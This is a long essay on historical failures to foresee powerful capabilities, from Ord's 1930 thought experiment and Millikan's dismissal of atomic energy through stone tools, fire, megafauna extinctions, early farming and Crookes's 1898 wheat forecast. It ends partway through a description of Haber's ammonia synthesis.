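# Powers nobody foresaw: tools, farming, weapons and the forecasting of dangerous capabilities

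## What it means for a capability to be unforeseen

A capability is something a person, group or machine can reliably do, such as fly or destroy a city. Human societies have several times gained capabilities that the best-informed people of an earlier time did not expect. Unforeseen capabilities matter for safety because a society can hardly prepare for a danger that nobody has thought of or that its experts have dismissed.

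In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning those that might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially the ones people create.

Ord gives his reasons in a footnote. Nuclear weapons would not have made the list, because physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, only in 1938. Engineered pandemics would not have made it either, since scientists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. Nobody had yet built a computer, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence and its risks until the 1950s. The idea that human activity might warm the planet dates from 1896, but it began to gain support only in the 1960s and became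 widely recognized as a risk only in the 1980s.

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes this passage and extrapolates from it. Natural hazards look least threatening, the dangers that arose in the twentieth century look worse, and the most likely catastrophes depend on technology that does not exist yet. If the pattern continues, there may be worse dangers that nobody has listed. The essay expresses no more than 50 per cent confidence in this reasoning.

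Ord is probably right about what a list from 1930 would have left out, but it is less clear that scientists would have left these things out because they had never thought of them. In September 1928 the physicist Robert Millikan addressed the Society of Chemical Industry in New York on where mankind might find its energy. He was a fair representative of the scientific establishment, as Du Bridge and Epstein, in *Robert Andrews Millikan* (online 2024), call him the most renowned physicist in the United States at the height of his career. Millikan (1928), in *Available Energy*, described a fear that some scientist tinkering with the energy inside atoms would one day blow up the globe, and called it "a foolish bugaboo".

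Millikan's argument started from Einstein's equation E = mc², by which a nuclear change releases energy only if the products have less mass than the original atom. The missing mass m becomes energy E. Francis Aston's recent, very precise measurements of atomic masses at Cambridge implied that no element of atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by emitting an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Such elements make up more than 99 per cent of all matter. Some very heavy elements do release energy as they decay, but Millikan considered them too rare to matter.

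He was right about common matter, and the process he described never endangered the globe. His mistake was in the part he set aside. He had asked how much heavy material there was, but it mattered more how much energy a small amount could release, and how fast, in a reaction nobody had yet seen. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the Hiroshima bomb as bringing together two inert bodies, each small enough for one person to carry safely.

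### Four ways of failing to foresee

Millikan had the idea but judged it wrongly. This is a different failure of foresight from never having the idea, and it helps to give each kind of failure its own name.

A capability is unconceived if nobody had thought of it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, not even the most daring prophet had suggested that people might see inside the human body.

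A capability is doubted if the idea existed but leading experts thought it impossible or remote. The astronomer Simon Newcomb offered a proof that flight was impossible, though according to Clarke all the basic facts of aeronautics were already available.

A capability is misjudged if people expected it but wrongly predicted its scale, uses or effects. The car is a mild example. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* recounts that Clarke used to say anyone could imagine a horseless carriage, but that it was hard to imagine the vast parking lots that would follow once everyone had one.

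A capability is hidden if insiders knew it was coming and others did not. The atomic bomb was hidden in this sense, because the American government kept the work secret from the public during the war. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) stresses that the bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's first warning letter to President Roosevelt.

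Whether a capability was foreseen therefore depends on the date and on whom one asks. Nuclear explosives went through all four conditions within a lifetime. A physicist of 1890 had no idea of them. Millikan in 1928 knew of the fear and rejected it. In 1943 the project was secret from nearly everyone, and at least one insider continued to doubt it. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the war, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that they had wrongly assumed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb was inert.

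Clarke's simpler scheme has two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but will not accept where they lead. Newcomb is his example. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not allow that they might exist. Clarke's example is Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom and made fun of people who hoped to harness its energy. Both kinds of failure occur among doubted capabilities, since Newcomb and Rutherford each doubted something that other people had imagined. Better reasoning might have corrected Newcomb's mistake, but it would not have corrected Rutherford's (or Millikan's), which depended on a discovery not yet made. The physicists are therefore the more troubling case for anyone worried about the limits of foresight.

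Ord's four items seem to fall into different groups when sorted this way. Nuclear energy and global warming were both doubted, although global warming had been in the scientific literature for 34 years by 1930. The computer had not been built, but Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of an automatic calculating machine in the nineteenth century, and his biographer judged soon after his death that it would remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Genetic engineering looks like the best candidate for something unconceived, but the date in Ord's footnote is that of the first demonstration, so it doesn't show when somebody first thought of it.

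The scientists in the thought experiment might also not have understood the question. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* describes the idea that humanity could lose its entire potential as surprisingly recent. For most of Western history, people assumed that the total amount of value in the world stayed constant whatever happened. A list from 1930 would have left some things out because hardly anyone was in the habit of making such lists.

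### Latent capabilities, dual use and existential risk

A latent capability is a power that the laws of nature or existing knowledge already allow but that nobody has yet found. Clarke imagines someone telling a scientist around 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, harmless when apart, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal if brought together suddenly. The scientist would have called this magic and could have explained exactly why. Energy has to come from a source such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and the claimed amount was more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply. The uranium would still have exploded. Castle Bravo was a more modest example of a latent capability, since its designers knew a great deal of nuclear physics and still missed what one ingredient would do.

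Knowledge or technology is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is dual use, because people who learn to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make things worse. Quantum mechanics, for example, underlies semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann made the same point in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs".

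An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential, a definition that goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom added that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding could not be sure. Most dangerous capabilities fall well short of this threshold. An unforeseen weapon can kill a great many people without threatening the species, so Ord's list covers only the extreme end of the subject.

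It also matters whether an unlisted danger comes from nature or from human skill. Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 500 chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is under 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century, and this estimate includes natural hazards that nobody has identified. The reasoning is not conclusive because, as Bostrom warns, observers will always find that they have survived, however lucky that survival was. We have no comparable record for powers that people have held for less than a century or do not yet hold.

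### The argument from history

With these terms, the inference that Ord's thought experiment suggests can be set out in steps.

1. Past societies gained great powers that they did not foresee.
2. Our position resembles theirs in the respects that made those powers hard to foresee.
3. Great powers are usually dual use, so some of those still to come will be dangerous.
4. Therefore we should expect dangerous capabilities that are on no present list.

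This is an induction with a modest conclusion. It gives no date, probability or description of the danger, and it does not go as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless governance changes greatly. "On no present list" must mean that no list includes the danger by name, because some lists include an entry for dangers they have missed. Bostrom's catalogue of sudden extinction scenarios has an entry called "Something unforeseen", and Ord's table of estimates has a row for unforeseen risks of human origin. There are now enough lists that a literature review, *What could go wrong?*, catalogues them.

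Evidence for premise 1 comes from histories of particular inventions, which can show who expected each capability, when, and why, and from general records of forecasting, which show how common failures of foresight are. Premise 2, that our position resembles that of earlier societies, needs evidence about why those societies failed to foresee capabilities. If they hadn't yet discovered vital facts, it matters how many such facts remain undiscovered. It matters who keeps secrets now if the cause was government secrecy. Evidence for premise 3 comes from what people did with each capability once they had it.

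The four ways of failing do not support the conclusion equally. Only an unconceived capability is missing from every list. A doubted capability is already on somebody's list with a probability close to zero, a misjudged one is listed with the wrong description, and a hidden one is on a list that most people cannot read. If the great surprises of the past turn out to have been mostly doubted or misjudged, the history would support a somewhat different conclusion, that the serious dangers may well be on present lists, among the entries that experts rank low.

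Successful foresight counts against premise 1. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon wrote of ships that would go faster with one man steering than with a full crew, of chariots that moved without animals, and of flying machines. Clarke observes that all of this came true, but that the prediction was more an act of faith than of logic. Bacon therefore seems to deserve only partial credit. He had no way of telling which of his machines were possible, and his flying machine beat the air with wings like a bird's. A forecast that gave a mechanism and a rough date would be much stronger evidence against the premise, even if nobody acted on it. Bostrom notes, for example, that people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

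Exaggerated alarms are a reason to doubt premise 3. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air and concluded that it would not. A commenter on *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues that if many newly discovered risks later prove small, people should worry less about undiscovered ones. The essay itself considers a similar idea, that recent risks look large because people assign high probabilities to whatever they understand poorly and lower them as they learn. Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. Some early fears that they would end the world rested on mechanisms that no longer seem worrying. But scientists did not think of nuclear winter until 1982–83, when the weapons had existed for nearly forty years. Nuclear winter is the possible collapse of the climate after a large nuclear war.

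The cases may also be unrepresentative because of selection bias. People retell the story of Rutherford because he was wrong, but they rarely mention the many times an eminent scientist called something impossible and was right. Premise 1 could therefore be true of the famous examples but a poor guide to how often such surprises occur.

One objection to Premise 2 is that people today look for dangers in a way that nobody did in 1930. Another commenter on the essay suggests that the categories on Ord's list are broad enough to cover much of the range of possible risks, so few would be truly unknown, though a familiar category might still contain new ways for a catastrophe to happen. The essay's author had tried to draw up a complete classification but gave up after about a dozen entries, one of which was extinction through a worldwide loss of the motivation to have children. Entries that broad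 are easy to produce, but they are too vague about where a danger would come from for anyone to judge how likely it is.

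## Stone tools and fire

Stone tools are the earliest case of a capability that grew far beyond what its first holders probably had in mind. Unlike Millikan, the makers left no written record of what they expected, so archaeologists have to infer it from the tools and their dates, with some help from experiments on living people.

### From flakes to fire

The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago. Their makers were hominins, the group that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. The Oldowan, a tradition of sharp flakes struck from stones, appeared around 2.6 million years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* explains that Oldowan makers struck materials such as flint and basalt to split them and leave a sharp edge. Hominins seem to have kept this skill once they had it. Key,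 Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that the knowledge had died out.

Hand axes, larger stones worked into a regular shape, came about 1.5 million years after the first tools. Courthouse News (2024) describes the improvements that followed as slow. Later makers learned to prepare a core, shaping a block of stone so that a further blow would detach a flake of the form they wanted. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes a site at Jaljulia in Israel where people used prepared cores and struck flakes of this kind from hand axes too. By about 243,000 to 191,000 years ago, points made by the Levallois method, a form of core preparation, were widespread from Africa to Eurasia. Archaeologists often interpret them as spear tips,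 which the makers would have had to haft, or fix to a wooden shaft.

The use of fire overlaps with most of this sequence. The earliest possible traces come from Kenya, 1.6 to 1.4 million years ago, followed by South African caves at 1.0 to 0.8 million years and a lakeside site in Israel at about 780,000 years. People at these sites could have used fire without knowing how to make it, by taking it from wildfires and keeping it alive. Even this use is uncertain at the oldest sites. The evidence at Chesowanja in Kenya is a few lumps of baked clay, and *The discovery of fire by humans* notes that a natural blaze nearby could have baked them.

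Until recently the oldest direct evidence of people making fire came from Neanderthal sites in France, about 50,000 years old. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, December 2025) described a much older site at Barnham in eastern England. The team found a patch of reddened silt, about 55 by 30 centimetres, on a land surface some 400,000 years old, with heat-shattered hand axes close by. Parts of the silt had reached more than 750 °C. When the team heated similar silt in the laboratory, its magnetic properties came closest to those of the ancient patch after a dozen or more separate heatings. This suggests a hearth, because wildfires seldom return to the same small spot.

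The evidence for making fire, as opposed to tending it, is two small fragments of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck against flint. Geological studies of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region had found no pyrite, so the team concludes that somebody brought it to the site.

The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks points out in *Sparking ancient fires* that the pyrite has turned into iron oxides, that one fragment was found on the surface, and that no flint at Barnham shows marks of striking. He thinks the fragments suggest that people knew the method, but do not show that they lit this fire. He also thinks the search for the earliest date of fire-making is misguided. People who organised their lives around fire hundreds of thousands of years earlier already had to choose fuel, gather tinder and carry embers, and he does not believe they relied on lightning to start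 their fires.

Other specialists disagree about how much the find proves. Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University said the team "seem to be stretching the evidence" (Metcalfe 2025, *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*). Dennis Sandgathe, who doubts many such claims, found this one compelling but still thinks fire-making was exceedingly rare at the time. Barnham is therefore strong evidence of a hearth but somewhat weaker evidence that people lit the fire. *Use it or lose it* also disputes the French evidence, objecting that nobody found pyrite on the hand axes and that the experiments used to interpret their scratches were not blind. Fire-making could also have begun earlier, since Andreu Ollé, an archaeologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago*, believes that rubbing plant materials together is an easier way to make fire,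 and this method is much less likely to leave a trace.

### How culture accumulates

The later tools in this sequence are products of cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last. A learner copies a technique slightly differently, by accident or as a deliberate trial, and if the change is useful, other people copy the new version. The group retains the improvement, and later changes build on it. Researchers call this retention the ratchet effect. After enough rounds, the group has techniques that no single person could have invented. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, list three ways a group can build something new from what it already has: chaining elements, recombining them, and repurposing them.

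A hafted spear needs a stone point, a shaft and something to hold them together. One early adhesive was tar made by heating birch bark, which required control of fire. People had probably used fire for warmth and cooking long before then, and whoever first kept a fire going is unlikely to have foreseen its use in making spears.

Marie Soressi, an archaeologist at Leiden, told Science News in *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* that people may well have invented fire-making and then lost it because there were so few of them. If so, fire-making has a less continuous history than stone flaking.

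In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps that went into making stone tools to find out when cumulative culture began. Their baseline for how far a toolmaker could get without inherited knowledge came from the tools of nonhuman primates, the attempts of modern people with no experience of flaking stone, and experiments in which flakes came off at random. These took between one and six steps.

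Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that the oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took only two to four steps to make. Tools from then until about 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, barely more than the baseline. After that the number rose quickly, to between 5 and 18, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

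This date is a minimum, because a short sequence of steps shows only that one person could have worked out the tool alone, not that anyone did. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have accumulated earlier and left nothing behind. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure, because a short procedure can be hard to learn. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses difficulty instead and reaches a similar date for the earliest cumulative culture, between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, on the grounds that people can hardly learn to make the late hand axes and hafted tools just by watching.

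*Complexity and technological evolution*, which appeared before the 2024 study, argued more generally that no existing dataset was adequate for testing whether technology grows more complex over time. Colagè and d'Errico also report the archaeologist Ceri Shipton's view that some Stone Age traditions accumulated improvements while others stayed the same or went in cycles. The measured rise after 600,000 years ago is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, though the estimated date could easily shift.

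### Improvement without understanding

In cumulative culture, people might improve a tool because they understand it better, or they might keep whatever works without knowing why. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that distinguished between these two processes.

They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in 12 positions, which gave 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. Only the wheel's moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass determined its speed. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up faster. A wheel that is heavier towards the top and front also gets a better start. These aims conflict to some extent, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

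French university students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did. After the five attempts, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast. A student guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

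| 14 chains, arrangements only | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have travelled at about 154 metres per hour. Four handovers closed about 71 per cent of the gap to that speed, but understanding did not improve.

In a second set of 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speeds rose at much the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, 6 received both principles, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited only one of the principles came to understand it better and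 the other worse, apparently because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

The experiment shows that a technology can get much better over a few generations without its makers understanding it any better. It does not establish that early toolmakers worked this way. The students had an exact speed after every attempt, and all but the first in each chain also had an exact record of the previous student's last two wheels. Stone Age apprentices had nothing comparable. Even without a theory, the students also tended to put the centre of mass in the useful part of the wheel, and Derex and his colleagues accept that these intuitions sped up the improvement.

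Critics of the wider position give reasoning a larger role. O'Brien and Bentley (2020), in *A long view of cumulative technological culture*, agree that the emergence of this culture was tied to technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave. Archaeological evidence gives this some support. Someone who prepares a core has a particular flake in mind before striking. If Davis and colleagues are right about Barnham, people there knew what pyrite could do and carried it to a place where they expected to want a fire. Colagè and d'Errico, who assessed how people could have passed on 103 Stone Age practices, think hominins could openly explain things to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and some speech.

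Early toolmakers could probably plan well for the next flake or the next camp, but they could not foresee where thousands of generations of such improvements would lead. The wheel experiment suggests why good judgement about the next step would not have been enough. Each student knew the aim and could see that the wheel was getting faster, but most could not have explained the principles behind the final design. Toolmakers did not even have a fixed aim to extrapolate from, because later people put old techniques to new uses.

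In the terms of the previous section, the eventual power of stone tools and fire was almost certainly unconceived. That counts in favour of premise 1, that past societies gained great powers they did not foresee. It does little for premise 2, because these societies had no writing and, as far as anyone knows, no habit of forecasting technology, so their position hardly resembles ours. (The gap that opened between humans and chimpanzees has a separate use as an argument about AI.)

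### The disappearance of the large animals

Over the last 50,000 years or so, most of the world's largest land animals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived. The losses included giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant and a giant marsupial, as well as predators such as sabre-toothed cats. If people caused the extinctions, they were the first global effect of human technology.

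The main alternative explanation is climate. The extinctions happened during the last cycle of glacial and warmer periods, and climatic shifts probably caused some of the largest mass extinctions much earlier in the Earth's history. Svenning and colleagues reject this explanation for three main reasons. First, the losses were overwhelmingly among large animals, while few plants, invertebrates or small vertebrates went extinct, a pattern unmatched in the previous 66 million years. Second, the extinctions happened at widely different times in different places. Third, they were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, severe in the Americas and nearly total in Australia and its neighbouring islands. The largest animals repeatedly disappeared after people arrived or settled more intensively.

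An earlier global analysis, *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014), reached the same conclusion. It compared countries using the ranges of all mammals of 10 kilograms or more that died out between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The two studies are not fully independent, since Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote both.

Australia is the most disputed case. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* compared 659 dated fossils with climate records and found that the extinctions did not track how dry or variable the climate was. It estimates that the large animals had disappeared from the whole continent about 13,500 years after people arrived. This delay fits gradual pressure from people better than sudden slaughter. Large animals breed slowly, so a small increase in deaths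 each year can eventually wipe out a species.

Svenning and colleagues call the subject controversial and cite several research groups that emphasise climate, even though most current work accepts that people at least contributed. Climate alone does not easily explain the regional pattern or the bias towards large animals, so people probably played a major role. It is less clear how much climate contributed in particular places.

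On any of these accounts, the hunters could not have foreseen the outcome. 13,500 years is 540 generations of 25 years each. A hunter might have noticed that game was scarcer than in a grandparent's stories, but nobody could have known how many animals were left across a continent, or that the same thing would happen on others. This failure was closer to misjudging a capability than to never conceiving of it. People made spears to kill animals and knew that spears worked, but they could not add up the effects. Ecologists now can, and Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47 per cent of living mammal species of 10 kilograms or more are threatened with extinction.

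## Farming, from the first crops to synthetic fertiliser

People have transformed their food supply twice. From about 12,000 years ago, groups in several parts of the world began to grow plants that their ancestors had gathered. In the twentieth century, chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air. The first farmers left no record of what they expected, so the evidence about them is as indirect as it was for stone tools. The second transition is fully documented, and the records include a forecast of this specific invention, made 15 years before the first factory opened.

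### How wild cereals became crops

When an ear of wild wheat or barley ripens, its central stem, the rachis, breaks at each joint and drops the grain, which is how the plant sows itself. Now and then a mutation produces a plant with a tough rachis that holds on to its grain. Such a plant leaves few descendants in the wild but does well in a field that people harvest and resow.

Suppose people cut the ears with sickles when the crop is nearly ripe. Many of the ordinary plants have already dropped some grain, or drop it when the sickle shakes them, while the tough-eared plants still hold all of theirs. The basket then contains a larger share of tough-eared grain than the field did. If people sow from the basket, the next crop starts with that larger share, which rises again at the next harvest, whether or not anyone notices that the plants differ.

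The effect depends on how people harvest. Beating ripe ears over a basket collects mostly the grain that falls easily, which favours the wild type, while cutting the crop green collects both types about equally. Sowing the same plot every year also weakens the effect, because grain dropped by the last crop comes up among the new plants.

In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies measured how strongly different harvesting methods favoured tough ears in living wild-type crops, and put the results into a mathematical model. They concluded that barley and two early wheats, einkorn and emmer, could become fully domesticated without conscious selection within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 or 30.

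A simplified calculation shows how the answer can vary so much. Suppose a wild-type plant contributes a fraction s less to the next sowing than a tough-eared plant does. Each harvest then multiplies the ratio of tough-eared to wild-type plants by 1/(1 − s). For tough-eared plants to go from one in a million to 99 in 100, this ratio has to grow by a factor of about 99 million. That takes about 20 harvests if s is 0.6, about 175 if s is 0.1, and more than 6,000 if s is 0.003.

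The archaeological record points to weak selection. Ears that shatter and drop their grain naturally have different scars from tough ears that need threshing, so archaeologists can count the two types in charred remains. *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006) found that tough-eared wheat emerged only about 9,500 years ago, and that shattering wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* reports that the change took at least two or three millennia in wheat and barley, and describes a similar process for rice in China. Estimates of the selection coefficient, s, for early rice are around 0.001 to 0.003.

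Hillman and Davies had worked out what could happen under favourable methods, but early farmers may not have used those methods. The farmers had good reason to cut their crops green, because they lost less grain that way. After a bad year, they could also have restocked with seed from wild stands.

*When half is more than the whole* argues that the proportions of shattering and non-shattering remains should not be read simply as a measure of progress towards domestication. Emmer has two copies of the gene that makes its ears brittle, and an ear holds together fully only if both copies are broken. A plant with one broken copy can drop part of its ear and keep the rest, so it may leave both kinds of remains. This objection makes the slow timetable less certain but doesn't establish a fast one.

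People could cultivate crops deliberately while selecting their traits unconsciously. They had to save grain they could have eaten, and sow it. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* argues that people were already doing this 23,000 years ago at Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee. The site has large quantities of wild wheat, barley and oats, many plants of the kind that later became field weeds, and the earliest known sickle blades. It also has more scars from tough ears than wild stands normally produce. The practice seems to have stopped there, and farming took hold in the region only about 10,000 years later. If this reading is right, people had the idea of cultivation long before it changed how they lived.

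Lentils and peas give another reason to think that early farmers selected plants deliberately. Most wild lentil seeds lie dormant after sowing, and each plant bears few seeds, so someone who sowed them without selecting might harvest little more than they had planted. The botanist Gideon Ladizinsky therefore argued in 1987 that people must have found and favoured plants whose seeds sprouted readily before cultivation was worth the trouble. Early farmers probably understood their plants well, but they could not have known how growing them would affect their own descendants.

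### What farming did to the farmers

World population just before farming was probably between 1 and 10 million. Two thousand years ago it was about 200 or 300 million. These estimates are rough, but the increase is larger than any plausible error in them.

Farming populations grew, but not because people became healthier. In 2016, Abigail Page and colleagues reported on the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom have given up mobile foraging. Women in the more settled camps had more children and also lost more of them, but the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths. Something similar may have happened in early villages, where mothers no longer had to carry small children from camp to camp and could have babies closer together.

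Skeletons suggest that this growth harmed individual farmers. In 2022 a team led by Stephanie Marciniak compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. When the team allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. Height recovered in later periods.

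Signs of disease on bones are harder to interpret. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who survived an illness for years, and one without them to someone who died quickly. A village whose cemetery has more damaged bones could therefore have been healthier than its neighbour. The usual view that farming made people less healthy is probably right for many places, but the evidence is weaker than confident accounts suggest.

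Infectious diseases linked to farming appeared long after it began. A 2025 survey of DNA from 1,313 ancient people in Europe and Asia found infections of animal origin only from about 6,500 years ago, thousands of years after people began keeping livestock. Measles needs a connected population of several hundred thousand to keep circulating. One genetic estimate dates its split from rinderpest, a cattle disease, to about the sixth century BC, when cities of that size were appearing.

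The first states came more than 4,000 years after the first crops, a delay that is hard to explain if farming alone was enough to produce them. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states depended on cereals because grain is easy to tax. It ripens above ground at a predictable time, and an official can measure it, carry it off and store it, whereas a farmer can leave cassava in the soil until he wants it. In 2022 the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found that hierarchies were more common where cereals had the advantage over root crops, which supports Scott's argument. Their data gave less support to the older explanation that productive land produced a surplus and the surplus produced rulers.

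When people first sowed wild barley, nobody had imagined tax collectors, epidemics or cities. By the time farming had produced them, the population was far too large to go back to gathering.

### Crookes and the wheat problem

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association, a large annual meeting of scientists, that the world was running short of wheat. In *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread, up from 371 million in 1871. They needed 2,324 million bushels a year for food and seed. The last harvest had yielded 1,921 million, and a surplus from the year before had hidden most of the shortfall.

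Crookes went through the wheat-growing countries and concluded that together they could add about 100 million acres. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, this land would feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931. After that, farmers would have to grow more wheat on each acre, which would require more nitrogen.

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but the atoms are bound in pairs that plants cannot split. The nitrogen must first be fixed, or combined with other elements in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. Bacteria on the roots of clover and other legumes do this slowly. Crookes doubted that farmers could rely on clover, because land that grows it too often turns barren. He also complained that Britain flushed £16 million worth of fixed nitrogen into the sea each year as sewage.

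He based his estimate of how much nitrogen the world would need on results from Rothamsted, an experimental farm in England. A field there had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over 13 years without manure, and 36.4 bushels over the next 13 years with 5 hundredweight (560 pounds) of nitrate of soda on each acre, along with other minerals. Each of the 24.5 extra bushels therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate. At that rate, raising the yield of the world's 163 million acres of wheat from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year.

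Chile had the only large deposits and exported about 1.2 million tons. On a generous estimate they might last 50 years at a million tons a year, but at the rate Crookes thought necessary they would last about four.

Crookes called the fixing of nitrogen from air "one of the great discoveries awaiting the ingenuity of chemists". He proposed using a strong electric current to burn air, which produces nitrous and nitric acids that can be made into nitrate. Using figures from Lord Rayleigh's laboratory, he calculated that cheap electricity from Niagara Falls could produce a ton of nitrate for £5, against £7 10s for the Chilean product. He added that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons without losing much of its flow.

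That last claim is inconsistent with his own figures. He estimated that each ton would require 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so 12 million tons would take about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, roughly four times the capacity of all the power stations at Niagara today.

The Spectator compared the address with the "sensational predictions" of the economist Stanley Jevons, who had warned in 1865 that Britain would run short of coal. The comparison was partly fair, because by 1931 the world had so much wheat that the price had collapsed. The surplus came from farming more land, with little help from synthetic fertiliser, which most farmers did not yet use. Canada was growing more than 25 million acres of wheat by 1931, though Crookes had dismissed hopes for its prairies, where he counted 1.29 million acres in Manitoba and the Northwest.

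Crookes was right about a more immediate danger, that war could cut off Britain's wheat imports. Britain imported three-quarters of its wheat and held at most 14 weeks' supply, and he urged the country to treat wheat as a munition of war. German submarines were sinking the grain ships when Crookes reissued his argument, with an answer to his critics, in *The Wheat Problem* (1917). Lord Rhondda, the minister responsible for food, wrote the introduction.

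Crookes's address is among the best technological forecasts on record. He identified the need, the raw material and the profession that would solve the problem, although he didn't know which method would succeed. Cases like this count against the premise that societies fail to foresee the great powers they acquire.

### From Haber's laboratory to the factory

Engineers in Norway made the electric method work from 1905 using cheap hydroelectric power, but it needed a great deal of energy. On Rayleigh's figures, an arc used about 295 megajoules for each kilogram of nitrogen. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) gives a figure of at least 32 megajoules for the process that replaced it.

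The German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways, so ammonia also breaks down. Haber had to find conditions in which enough of it remained. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperature also favours ammonia, but cold nitrogen hardly reacts. When Haber first measured the balance, at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, he found only around one part of ammonia in ten thousand. He needed very high pressure and a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up) that would let him work at a lower temperature.

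In a factory the process has six steps.

1. Workers make hydrogen. The first plants passed steam over red-hot coke, which gives hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and then used more steam to turn the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and further hydrogen. Most plants now start from natural gas.
2. They obtain nitrogen from air by removing the oxygen.
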